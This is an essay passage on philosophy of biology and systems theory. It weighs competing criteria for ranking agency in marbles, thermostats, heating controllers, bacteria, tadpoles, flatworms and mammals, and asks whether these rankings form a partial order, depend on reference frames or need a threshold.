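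More recent reviews favour additional sources of heat. *Molecular Regulation of Thermogenic Mechanisms in Beige Adipocytes* (2024) describes two candidates, where cells use up energy by moving calcium back and forth or by repeatedly converting creatine, a molecule that stores energy. It also notes that Min and Tibetan pigs tolerate cold even though pigs have no UCP1. *UCP1-Dependent Thermogenic Adipose Tissue in Human Disease* (July 2026) lists both among the pathways that can compensate for missing UCP1.

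If these reviews are right, the mice have another spare means of producing heat. It would count as acquired only if it grew because it had warmed the animal. If it grows simply because the animal is cold, it is an inherited response that takes time to develop.

### A federation and the unity condition

Romanovsky calls the temperature system a federation of independent loops. This counts against the idea that a mammal always compares its ways of keeping warm, but it helps the mammal meet Bennett's unity condition. If one central mechanism produced every response, a single mechanistic generalisation might cover them all. With separate loops, the responses may have nothing in common except that they keep the animal warm. Natural selection can also explain why the animal has all these loops, as Bennett requires, because each one helped the animal's ancestors survive.

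The internal loops alone don't place the mammal high on Bennett's scale, though, because there are only a few of them and he has thousands of mechanisms in mind. Behaviour adds many more. A rat can walk to a warmer place, huddle with others, build a nest or press a lever, and it can learn which of these works in its surroundings.

Someone who thinks that only selection adds agency would need evidence that the animal compares its means, which the lesion studies don't provide. A rat that seeks warmth after losing its internal responses may do so only because its skin is cold. A better test would let a healthy rat choose between two heat sources, then change the effort one requires. If the rat switched before its temperature fell, thresholds for skin and core temperature could not explain the switch.

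### Faces, kidneys and heads

Embryos also reach a normal state from abnormal starting points, and the biologist Michael Levin treats this as a kind of problem-solving. He looks for the same pattern in the growth of bodies that William James looked for in the movements of animals, a fixed end with variable means. For Levin, the end is normal anatomy, and the means are the movements and changes of cells.

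In his 2023 paper *Bioelectric networks*, Levin pictures an embryo as moving through a space of possible shapes. If it could make only small improvements, it might get stuck at a shape that every small change made worse, even though a better one lay further off. James's air bubbles get stuck under a jar for much the same reason. In one of Levin's examples, an early human embryo splits in two, and the halves grow into twins rather than half-bodies.

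Vandenberg and colleagues reported in 2012 that displaced organs in a tadpole's face can move to nearly normal positions. Levin stresses that they travel by unusual paths and over different distances, as needed. This rules out an instruction to move a fixed distance. Suppose an eye normally moves forward by 1 millimetre but starts 0.3 millimetres too far back. Moving the usual distance would leave it 0.3 millimetres short. It has to move 1.3 millimetres to reach the right position, so something must affect how far it goes.

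The finding supports flexible means only in the sense of plasticity, since the organs reach the same place by different paths but may always do so by the same process, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The tadpole would be more like a thermostat if its tissues measured the error in an organ's position, but *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) notes that earlier work had left unclear how the animals detect a defect. The ability also has limits, since that study concerns static defects, which do not correct themselves.

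In 1945 Gerhard Fankhauser described newts with abnormally large cells. Their kidney tubules were about the normal size, but each had fewer cells around its circumference. Four cells that each cover 20 micrometres of the circumference make the same ring as eight that each cover 10. If a single cell is large enough to cover the whole circumference, it has to bend round to meet itself.

Levin emphasises that this last case uses a different process. Several cells normally cooperate to form a tubule, whereas a single giant cell forms one by bending its internal skeleton. So the newt has a second means of forming a tubule, not just a second path, which makes it stronger evidence than the tadpole. But the result shows only that the newt has this spare means, not that it compared bending with cooperation. A very large cell might bend its skeleton automatically when it receives the usual signals.

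In 2019 Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported that flatworms exposed to barium, which disrupts the flow of potassium through cell membranes, lost their heads and grew new ones that could tolerate barium. The worms' ancestors probably didn't encounter so much barium, so they are unlikely to have evolved a response specific to it.

This is the best candidate for an acquired means in development, but whether it qualifies depends on how the worms arrived at the change. If their cells varied the activity of their genes and kept a combination because it worked, the worms acquired a means much as Ashby's homeostat does. If barium triggered an inherited response to some broader kind of stress, the worms used a spare means they already had, which happened to help.

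A completely blind search seems unlikely because, as with the homeostat, it would be very slow if many settings had to be right at once. An existing stress response could have narrowed the options. Exposing worms to barium more than once would help distinguish the explanations. If they had acquired a new means and kept it, they should adapt faster the second time, although an inherited response that stayed active would also speed up adaptation for a while.

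### Levin's scale of agency

Levin's scale ranks a system by the kind of model that works best for predicting, communicating with and controlling it. According to his 2022 definition, quoted in *Biological agency*, a system has more agency if this model has to describe it at a higher level, in terms of its goals, stresses, capabilities and preferences. Changing what a clock does requires altering its parts, while changing what a thermostat does only requires turning the dial. An animal can learn from rewards, and a person may respond to reasons.

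On this scale, a back-up heater does little to raise a thermostat's rank, because turning the dial is still the best way to control the thermostat. The house controller ranks higher because people can also influence it by entering a new gas price. A controller that learns could rank higher still, because people could train it by changing which devices warm the room. A system therefore ranks higher for selecting or learning its means than for having spare ones.

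If Romanovsky is right, a mammal has no single setting that controls all its responses to cold, and bacterial toxin can shift the threshold for one response by 2 °C while hardly moving the threshold for another. So a goal-based model fits a thermostat better than it fits the mammal's internal temperature control. The mammal still ranks higher in agency overall because people can train it.

The best way to control a system also depends on the tools available. If a new drug could move all the mammal's thresholds together, it would become easier to control the animal by changing its target temperature, even though the animal had not changed. Levin's scale depends on the observer in this way, as does Dennett's intentional stance. Levin and Dennett wrote together about cells as agents, in a limited sense that requires cells to use information to perform tasks but not to have minds or consciousness.

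### Does calling organisms agents explain anything?

In *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* in 2025, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that it does not. One of their main targets is Sultan (2022), who proposes using a perspective based on biological agency to fill gaps in current explanations, including how complex traits such as the insect wing first arose. DiFrisco and Gawne think goal-directedness is either adaptation, which natural selection explains, or involves mental representations, which perhaps only a few kinds of animal have. They think this leaves nothing for a general notion of agency to explain.

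DiFrisco and Gawne apply this to an organism with two means to a goal. *E. coli* can digest glucose or lactose, and it switches to lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is present. Two proteins detect the sugars and control the genes that the bacterium needs to digest lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to call this "multistability" rather than choice, meaning that a system has several stable patterns of activity and can move between them. A layer of liquid heated from below can also switch between patterns of flow, and we don't need to describe that as a choice.

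This is a strong objection to counting stable patterns as means to a goal. It is weaker against counting the bacterium's two sugars, because both patterns keep the bacterium alive, whereas the patterns of flow need not serve a common goal. DiFrisco and Gawne would answer, correctly, that selection explains why both patterns help the bacterium, but this supports Bennett's requirement that the mechanisms exist because they serve the goal.

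They also object to the claim that a whole organism controls its parts. A researcher can't test this by changing the whole organism while leaving its parts alone. Each of the temperature experiments instead altered a part, such as the preoptic area or the gene for UCP1. Such experiments can show how the parts affect one another, but any coordinator they revealed would be another part.

A different problem for Levin's talk of target anatomies is how to tell which outcomes are goals. DiFrisco and Gawne ask how anyone could show, when a stem cell fails to mature and dies, that dying wasn't its goal. Multicellular organisms tend towards death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but death is not their goal. Saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing also doesn't explain why some wounds fail to heal, whereas studying the signals between cells might.

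The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error. He thinks biologists should explain agency by mechanisms, not treat it as a rival to mechanistic explanations. Photosynthesis is real even though chemists can describe it as light absorption and electron transfer. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare turns or when a particular fox gives up. Ball thinks a theory of agency could describe how animals combine information and settle conflicts between goals. He accepts that some writers have claimed too much for agency, and that nobody has shown that all organisms choose on the basis of desires.

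Levin's reply rebuts the argument that agency isn't real because mechanisms produce it. But it doesn't provide the evidence DiFrisco and Gawne ask for, a case where the concept of agency helps research more than existing explanations do. His view does suggest an experiment, such as moving a tadpole's eye to a place nobody has tried and predicting that it will still reach its normal position. But a biologist who thought feedback guided the eye would make the same prediction without calling the tissue an agent.

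Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position between the two. They say that goal-based explanations can be shorter, need less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works, but can also leave things out. On this view, the tadpole's target anatomy could be a useful guide for research even if a full account of the feedback eventually replaced it.

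DiFrisco and Gawne also challenge the idea that agency comes in degrees that extend down to the simplest systems. They argue that although flight evolved gradually, it doesn't help to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (July 2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour, and that applying it throughout biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all life. Ball answers that this restricts the word by definition, since many researchers use it without implying conscious deliberation.

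The comparison with flight shows that a trait can evolve gradually without every ancestor having some of it. But a trait that has a minimum can still vary in degree above it, as some birds fly further and manoeuvre better than others. The comparison also doesn't settle where the minimum for agency lies. If agency requires conscious deliberation, neither the newt's tubules nor the rat's shivering comes close. If it requires only that an individual come to use a means because it worked, a rat that has learned to press a lever for heat qualifies, and the flatworm might.

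## Whether the criteria fit on one scale

A rat that has learned to press a lever for heat does well on almost every criterion, and a marble does badly on almost all of them. The systems between them are harder to rank because each does well on some criteria and badly on others.

### The test cases side by side

The table gives a verdict on each test case. An asterisk marks a verdict from someone who proposed or defends the criterion, either on that system or on a close counterpart, such as a rock instead of a marble or a human instead of mammals. The other verdicts are inferences from the criteria.

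| System | Recovers from | Mechanisms serving the goal | Better short description | Adapts if effects change | Levels of internal control | Goal of its own | Compares options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Pushes | One | Device* | No* | Almost none* | No | No |
| On-off thermostat | Cold weather | One* | Tie* | No* | None or one | No* | No* |
| Thermostat with a back-up heater | Cold weather, furnace failure | Two | Unclear | No | One or two | No | No |
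| House controller | Cold and hot weather | A few | Goal | Only if someone enters new figures | Two or three | No | Yes |
| Controller that learns | Cold weather, loss of a device | A few | Goal, once it has learned | Yes | Two or three | No | Only past results |
| Bacterium | Currents | One | Device | No sign of it | A few* | Yes, if its swimming depends on its metabolism* | No* |
| Mammal | Cold, heat, some injuries | Many* | Goal | Yes* | Many* | Yes | Humans do*, others unclear |

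The first column lists disturbances because Lee and McShea's measures would rank a marble in honey highest. In the third column, the bacterium counts as a device because one short rule about tumbling describes its swimming, while the goal of reaching food predicts its individual moves hardly better than chance. The back-up heater is an unclear case because it lengthens the device description but also makes predictions from the goal worse. Another predictive measure would change this column. For example, the entropy-based score of MacDermott and colleagues gives the marble and the thermostat 1 bit each.

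According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, the thermostat has no goal of its own because people outside it specify what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success. The learning controller records which devices have warmed the room, but it doesn't predict what each would do tonight, so it doesn't compare options in the required sense. It is also unclear whether a rat compares its ways of keeping warm, since separate temperature thresholds could explain much of its behavior.

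### Pairs that switch places

Suppose a house controller has twenty devices and a fixed estimate of each one's effect, while a simple learner has two outputs and no estimates. The house controller can compare its devices and pick the cheapest one that will work, which the learner can't do. But if someone reverses the heater's effect, the learner soon stops using it, while the house controller keeps choosing it every cold, dark morning. The house controller therefore ranks above the learner if agency requires comparing options, but below it if agency requires adapting to changed effects.

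The order of the house controller and the bacterium also depends on the criterion. The controller selects among several means, and its goal predicts its behaviour better. But the bacterium starves if its swimming fails, whereas nothing happens to the controller if the house gets cold. Even an ordinary thermostat ranks above the bacterium on one criterion, because its goal describes its behaviour about as well as its switching rule does.

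One criterion can also rank a broken system above a working one. On Babcock and McShea's view, a thermostat gains agency if its sensor fails and a timer runs the furnace instead, even though it gets worse at keeping the temperature steady.

Adding more criteria would reverse more rankings. Kagan and colleagues discuss agents that seek to occupy a wide range of actions and states. These agents can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, while varying their behaviour much more, and Kagan and colleagues think they could be said to have greater agency. By that standard, a heating controller that used all its devices in turn for the sake of variety might outrank one that always used the cheapest. The second controller still ranks higher if the criterion is choosing the means that suits the circumstances.

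### What a partial order can settle

A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Here, *A* ≤ *B* means that system *B* does at least as well as system *A* by every criterion. If *A* ≤ *B* and *B* ≤ *C*, then *A* ≤ *C*, as in an ordinary ranking. But for some pairs, called incomparable, neither *A* ≤ *B* nor *B* ≤ *A* holds.

Many pairs of systems can be ranked without deciding which criterion matters most. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* contrasts a thermostat with an autonomous car. The thermostat only reacts to the temperature and has no model of its own. The car infers the state of its surroundings, models how steering and braking will change its position, and adjusts its driving to the conditions, so it ranks higher on all three of the paper's scales.

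In the table, the marble is at the bottom and a human is at the top. The thermostat is below both the house controller and the controller that learns, which are incomparable with each other. The bacterium is incomparable with all three. Leaving out the back-up heater, whose place is unclear, the other six systems can be ranked in eight ways without contradicting any verdict on which all the criteria agree. The thermostat must rank below the two controllers, which can go in either order, and the bacterium can go in any of four places among these three. The criteria alone don't favour any of the eight rankings.

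Someone could choose a ranking by weighting the criteria, but the result would depend almost entirely on the weights. For example, if the criteria are adapting without help, comparing options and having a goal of one's own, the controller that learns meets only the first, the house controller only the second and the bacterium only the third. If each system's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, the order of the systems is the order of the weights. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put the learning controller first and the bacterium last, and reversing the weights reverses that order. A weighting also needs common units, and nobody has shown how many levels of internal control are equivalent to one bit of predictability.

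Two systems can be incomparable even within a single theory, because each has something the other lacks. López-Díaz and Gershenson give the examples of a chemical system that keeps traces of its past but doesn't maintain itself, and a self-maintaining system that has no explicit means of sensing and responding. They consider such incomparability a substantive result. They reject a single continuum of agency because the components of agency can occur without one another, especially in engineered and collective systems.

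### Does each verdict depend on a frame?

Weighting assumes that people agree on the entries in the table, but Abel and colleagues argue that each entry depends on the observer's choices. They think that to say whether a thermostat has agency, someone must first choose its boundary, the variables that determine the source of its actions, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They call these four choices a reference frame and consider them arbitrary.

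The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with a person holding a stick. Depending on how the person uses the stick, we may count it as part of them or as an object they are holding. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is best for the program. A thermostat could be the box on the wall or the box together with its heaters.

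But these two boundaries define different systems, so one can have a single output and the other several devices without contradiction. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone. A cell's boundary is also less open to choice, because the cell builds its own membrane.

Abel and colleagues explain what it means to be the source of an action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The wall falls, but the energy comes from the ball. They then rely on *Discovering Agents*, in which either a finished device or its blueprint can count as the decision, depending on whether the investigator includes the blueprint in the causal diagram.

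The facts here support choosing the fuller diagram. It explains why the smaller one gave its result, since the makers changed the device between cases, but the smaller one can't explain the fuller one.

The choice of goal is harder to remove. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C fits the goal of doing so, and that a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises in mathematical attempts to infer a system's goal from its behavior. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because it makes every action equally good.

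Experiments can eliminate some of these goals. Turning the dial shows that the broken thermostat isn't following its setting. No experiment could count against the rock's supposed goal, but that is a reason to discard it, as with Dennett's lectern. Experiments still leave a choice between similar goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would be satisfied with cheese tomorrow, or with the legal rights to some cheese. An investigator could test whether cheese tomorrow would satisfy the mouse, but could always divide the goal more finely afterwards. So the goal is partly a matter of choice, although the remaining candidates may differ very little.

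Whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on the standard used. A thermostat that switches on at 66 degrees adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense of changing its switching rule. Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to.

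Zadeh's remark suggests that we can avoid this problem by asking which specific changes a system responds to. The thermostat responds to a change in temperature but not to a reversed heater, and we can establish both facts without making any further choice. The same method works for the thermostat that swaps its signals after ten minutes of failure. People may disagree about whether its rule has changed, but they can all see that it stops cooling a cold room.

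The claim that someone must state a frame is therefore better supported than the claim that the frame is arbitrary. It also doesn't follow that every system's agency varies with the frame. Abel and colleagues claim only that the source of action sometimes depends on the choice of variables, and that many systems count as adaptive by one standard but not by another. A healthy adult might meet all four conditions in every sensible frame, and a system that failed one condition in every sensible frame would lack agency in all of them.

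Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame, no proof of their main claim and no rule for choosing among frames. Physics has an exact definition of a frame for measuring speed, and a rule for converting speeds between frames. If a passenger walks forward at 3 mph in a train moving at 60 mph, she moves at 63 mph relative to the ground. There is no comparable rule for converting a thermostat's agency from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation might guide the choice of frame, which would bring their view close to Dennett's.

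*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes agenthood relative to what counts as outside the system, which large-scale states count as objects, how far ahead to look and what policy maintains the system. The paper denies that this relativity is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying the level of description. Two systems can then be compared fairly if the choices are the same for both.

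*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) connects the choice of description to entropy. A football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal, so many starting states lead to one kind of end state and the ball's entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible and lose no information, so the fall depends on describing the ball separately from everything else. The information about where the ball started must go somewhere outside that description. Similarly, a room that started at 50 degrees and one that started at 60 both end up near 68, but the first room's furnace has burned more gas. For Samengo, goal-directedness therefore depends on the description, but the system also physically needs a supply of order and somewhere to put its waste.

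Ball is more of a realist. In *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, he compares agency to a phase transition, such as water freezing, which is real even though it arises from interactions between molecules. The comparison shows that a property can be real without appearing in a description of the parts. It doesn't directly answer Abel and colleagues, because Ball is arguing against the idea that mechanisms leave no room for agency.

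### A threshold, or degrees all the way down?

Two recent papers set a threshold for agency that thermostats don't meet. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Emily Adlam, Kelvin McQueen and Mordecai Waegell require an agent to model the world, compare its options and reliably take the best one. They are interested in the agency people show when they deliberate, and they think a thermostat or a cell is "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense.

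In a purely quantum system, this threshold is sharp. Responding to a situation in one fixed way requires only one representation of it, but comparing two actions requires two copies. Suppose a device could copy the quantum states |0⟩ and |1⟩. Because quantum operations are linear, the device would turn the superposition *α*|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩, a single state that combines the two, into

*α*|0⟩|0⟩ + *β*|1⟩|1⟩.

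Two true copies would instead be

*α*²|0⟩|0⟩ + *αβ*|0⟩|1⟩ + *αβ*|1⟩|0⟩ + *β*²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are the same only if *α* or *β* is zero, so no device can perfectly copy every unknown quantum state. A purely quantum system could therefore have a perfect reflex but could not perfectly compare its options.

Adlam and colleagues accept that the distinction between agents and non-agents is a matter of degree for ordinary systems, which can copy information freely. A program that fits a simple curve to its data does little modelling, a large neural network may do much more, and other programs fall in between. Every test case is an ordinary system, so the sharp version of the threshold doesn't distinguish between them.

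João Dias Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, sets a threshold for agency in ordinary systems. An agent must have each of five elements at least in part: a standing aim, perception of its situation, an appraisal of what matters, selection within constraints, and feedback with revision. Ferreira also scores systems on nine elements, these five and four others, giving 1 point for an element that is fully present, 0.5 for one that is partly present and 0 for one that is absent. The thermostat scores 2 points out of 9, or 22%.

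The thermostat fails because it has no appraisal of what matters, not because its score is low. Such an appraisal must interpret the current input in light of something else the system keeps, such as a memory or a prediction of what an action would cause. It must also weigh how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed rule. A thermostat only checks whether the temperature has crossed a threshold. Adding a hundred heaters, each with its own threshold, would not supply this appraisal, but the house controller's estimates of effect and cost plausibly would.

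Ferreira's method gives both a score and a threshold for agency, but the threshold requires all five elements, so a system can score higher than another and still not be an agent. Ferreira gives 61% to a family of programs that decide when a user is worth interrupting, and 44% to a family organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Yet a system built only on the second approach is an agent, while one built only on the first is not, because it lacks constrained selection.

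A very small difference can also decide whether a system passes the threshold. Ferreira compares a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations with an assistant that has a lasting memory and can use tools. Their scores differ only in appraisal, which is absent in the first and partial in the second. That half point, about 6% of the total, makes the assistant an agent. Ferreira recommends flagging such cases and reporting the alternative classification where useful, but this makes the threshold look more like a convention for handling borderline cases than a discovery.

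Those who think even the simplest systems have some degree of agency don't need to draw such a line. Russell and Norvig list five kinds of agent in order of sophistication, starting with "simple reflex agents". A thermostat is a standard example. A robot vacuum that remembers where it has been is one step up, because it has a simple model of its surroundings. Levin goes further and argues that a memory can count as an agent, for example when a traumatic memory persists despite a person's attempts to suppress it.

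The best argument for this view is that someone could turn a thermostat into a planner by small steps. She could add, one at a time, a record of yesterday's weather, an estimate of how fast the house cools, a price for gas, and a comparison of two starting times. It would be strange if one of these additions turned something with no agency into an agent. But there can be a boundary between having no agency and having some, even if it is vague. A boy grows tall by small steps, but that doesn't mean he was slightly tall at birth. Ball's comparison with phase transitions also weakens the argument, because steady cooling can turn water to ice abruptly.

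A threshold with degrees above it and borderline cases around it seems to fit the examples best. Under this view, a memory or a marble need not have any agency, and a rat can still rank above a controller. However, the reversals remain, because people still have to decide which capacity sets the threshold. The house controller is above the threshold and the bacterium is below it if that capacity is comparing options, but their positions are reversed if it is having one's own goal.

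### Disputes about the word and disputes about capacities

Some of these disagreements would disappear if nobody used the word "agent". Russell and Norvig call the thermostat an agent, while Adlam and colleagues are looking for something more demanding. But both would agree that the thermostat follows a fixed rule and doesn't compare alternatives, so no experiment on it could show which side is right. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels. It notes that researchers may differ over which level qualifies as agency, and that philosophical discussions of morality and free will typically assume level 4.

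Other disagreements would remain, such as whether a bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism and whether a rat compares two sources of heat. People could settle the first by studying the bacterium's chemistry and the second by observing what the rat does when one source becomes harder to use. They wouldn't need to agree on what an agent is, and the answers would change entries in the table.

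Some social scientists would reject the table altogether. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular social settings, not a property that a system has to a greater or lesser extent. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". The grammar of some languages, such as Samoan, can give clues about whom a speaker regards as an agent, so researchers can study these attributions directly. Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies could avoid blame by persuading the public that their products are agents.

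Timaite and Castelle's account is plausible for questions about who is responsible for what a machine does. A manufacturer doesn't escape responsibility for a heating controller just because the controller can learn. But how people regard the controller doesn't affect whether it would stop using a reversed heater, so most of the entries in the table would still hold even if Timaite and Castelle are right about the word.

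Disagreements about which capacity matters most depend on what someone wants to know. A householder worried about faulty wiring has good reason to care whether a controller adapts when the effects of its devices change, while someone asking whether a bacterium can be harmed has more reason to care whether the bacterium's goal is its own.
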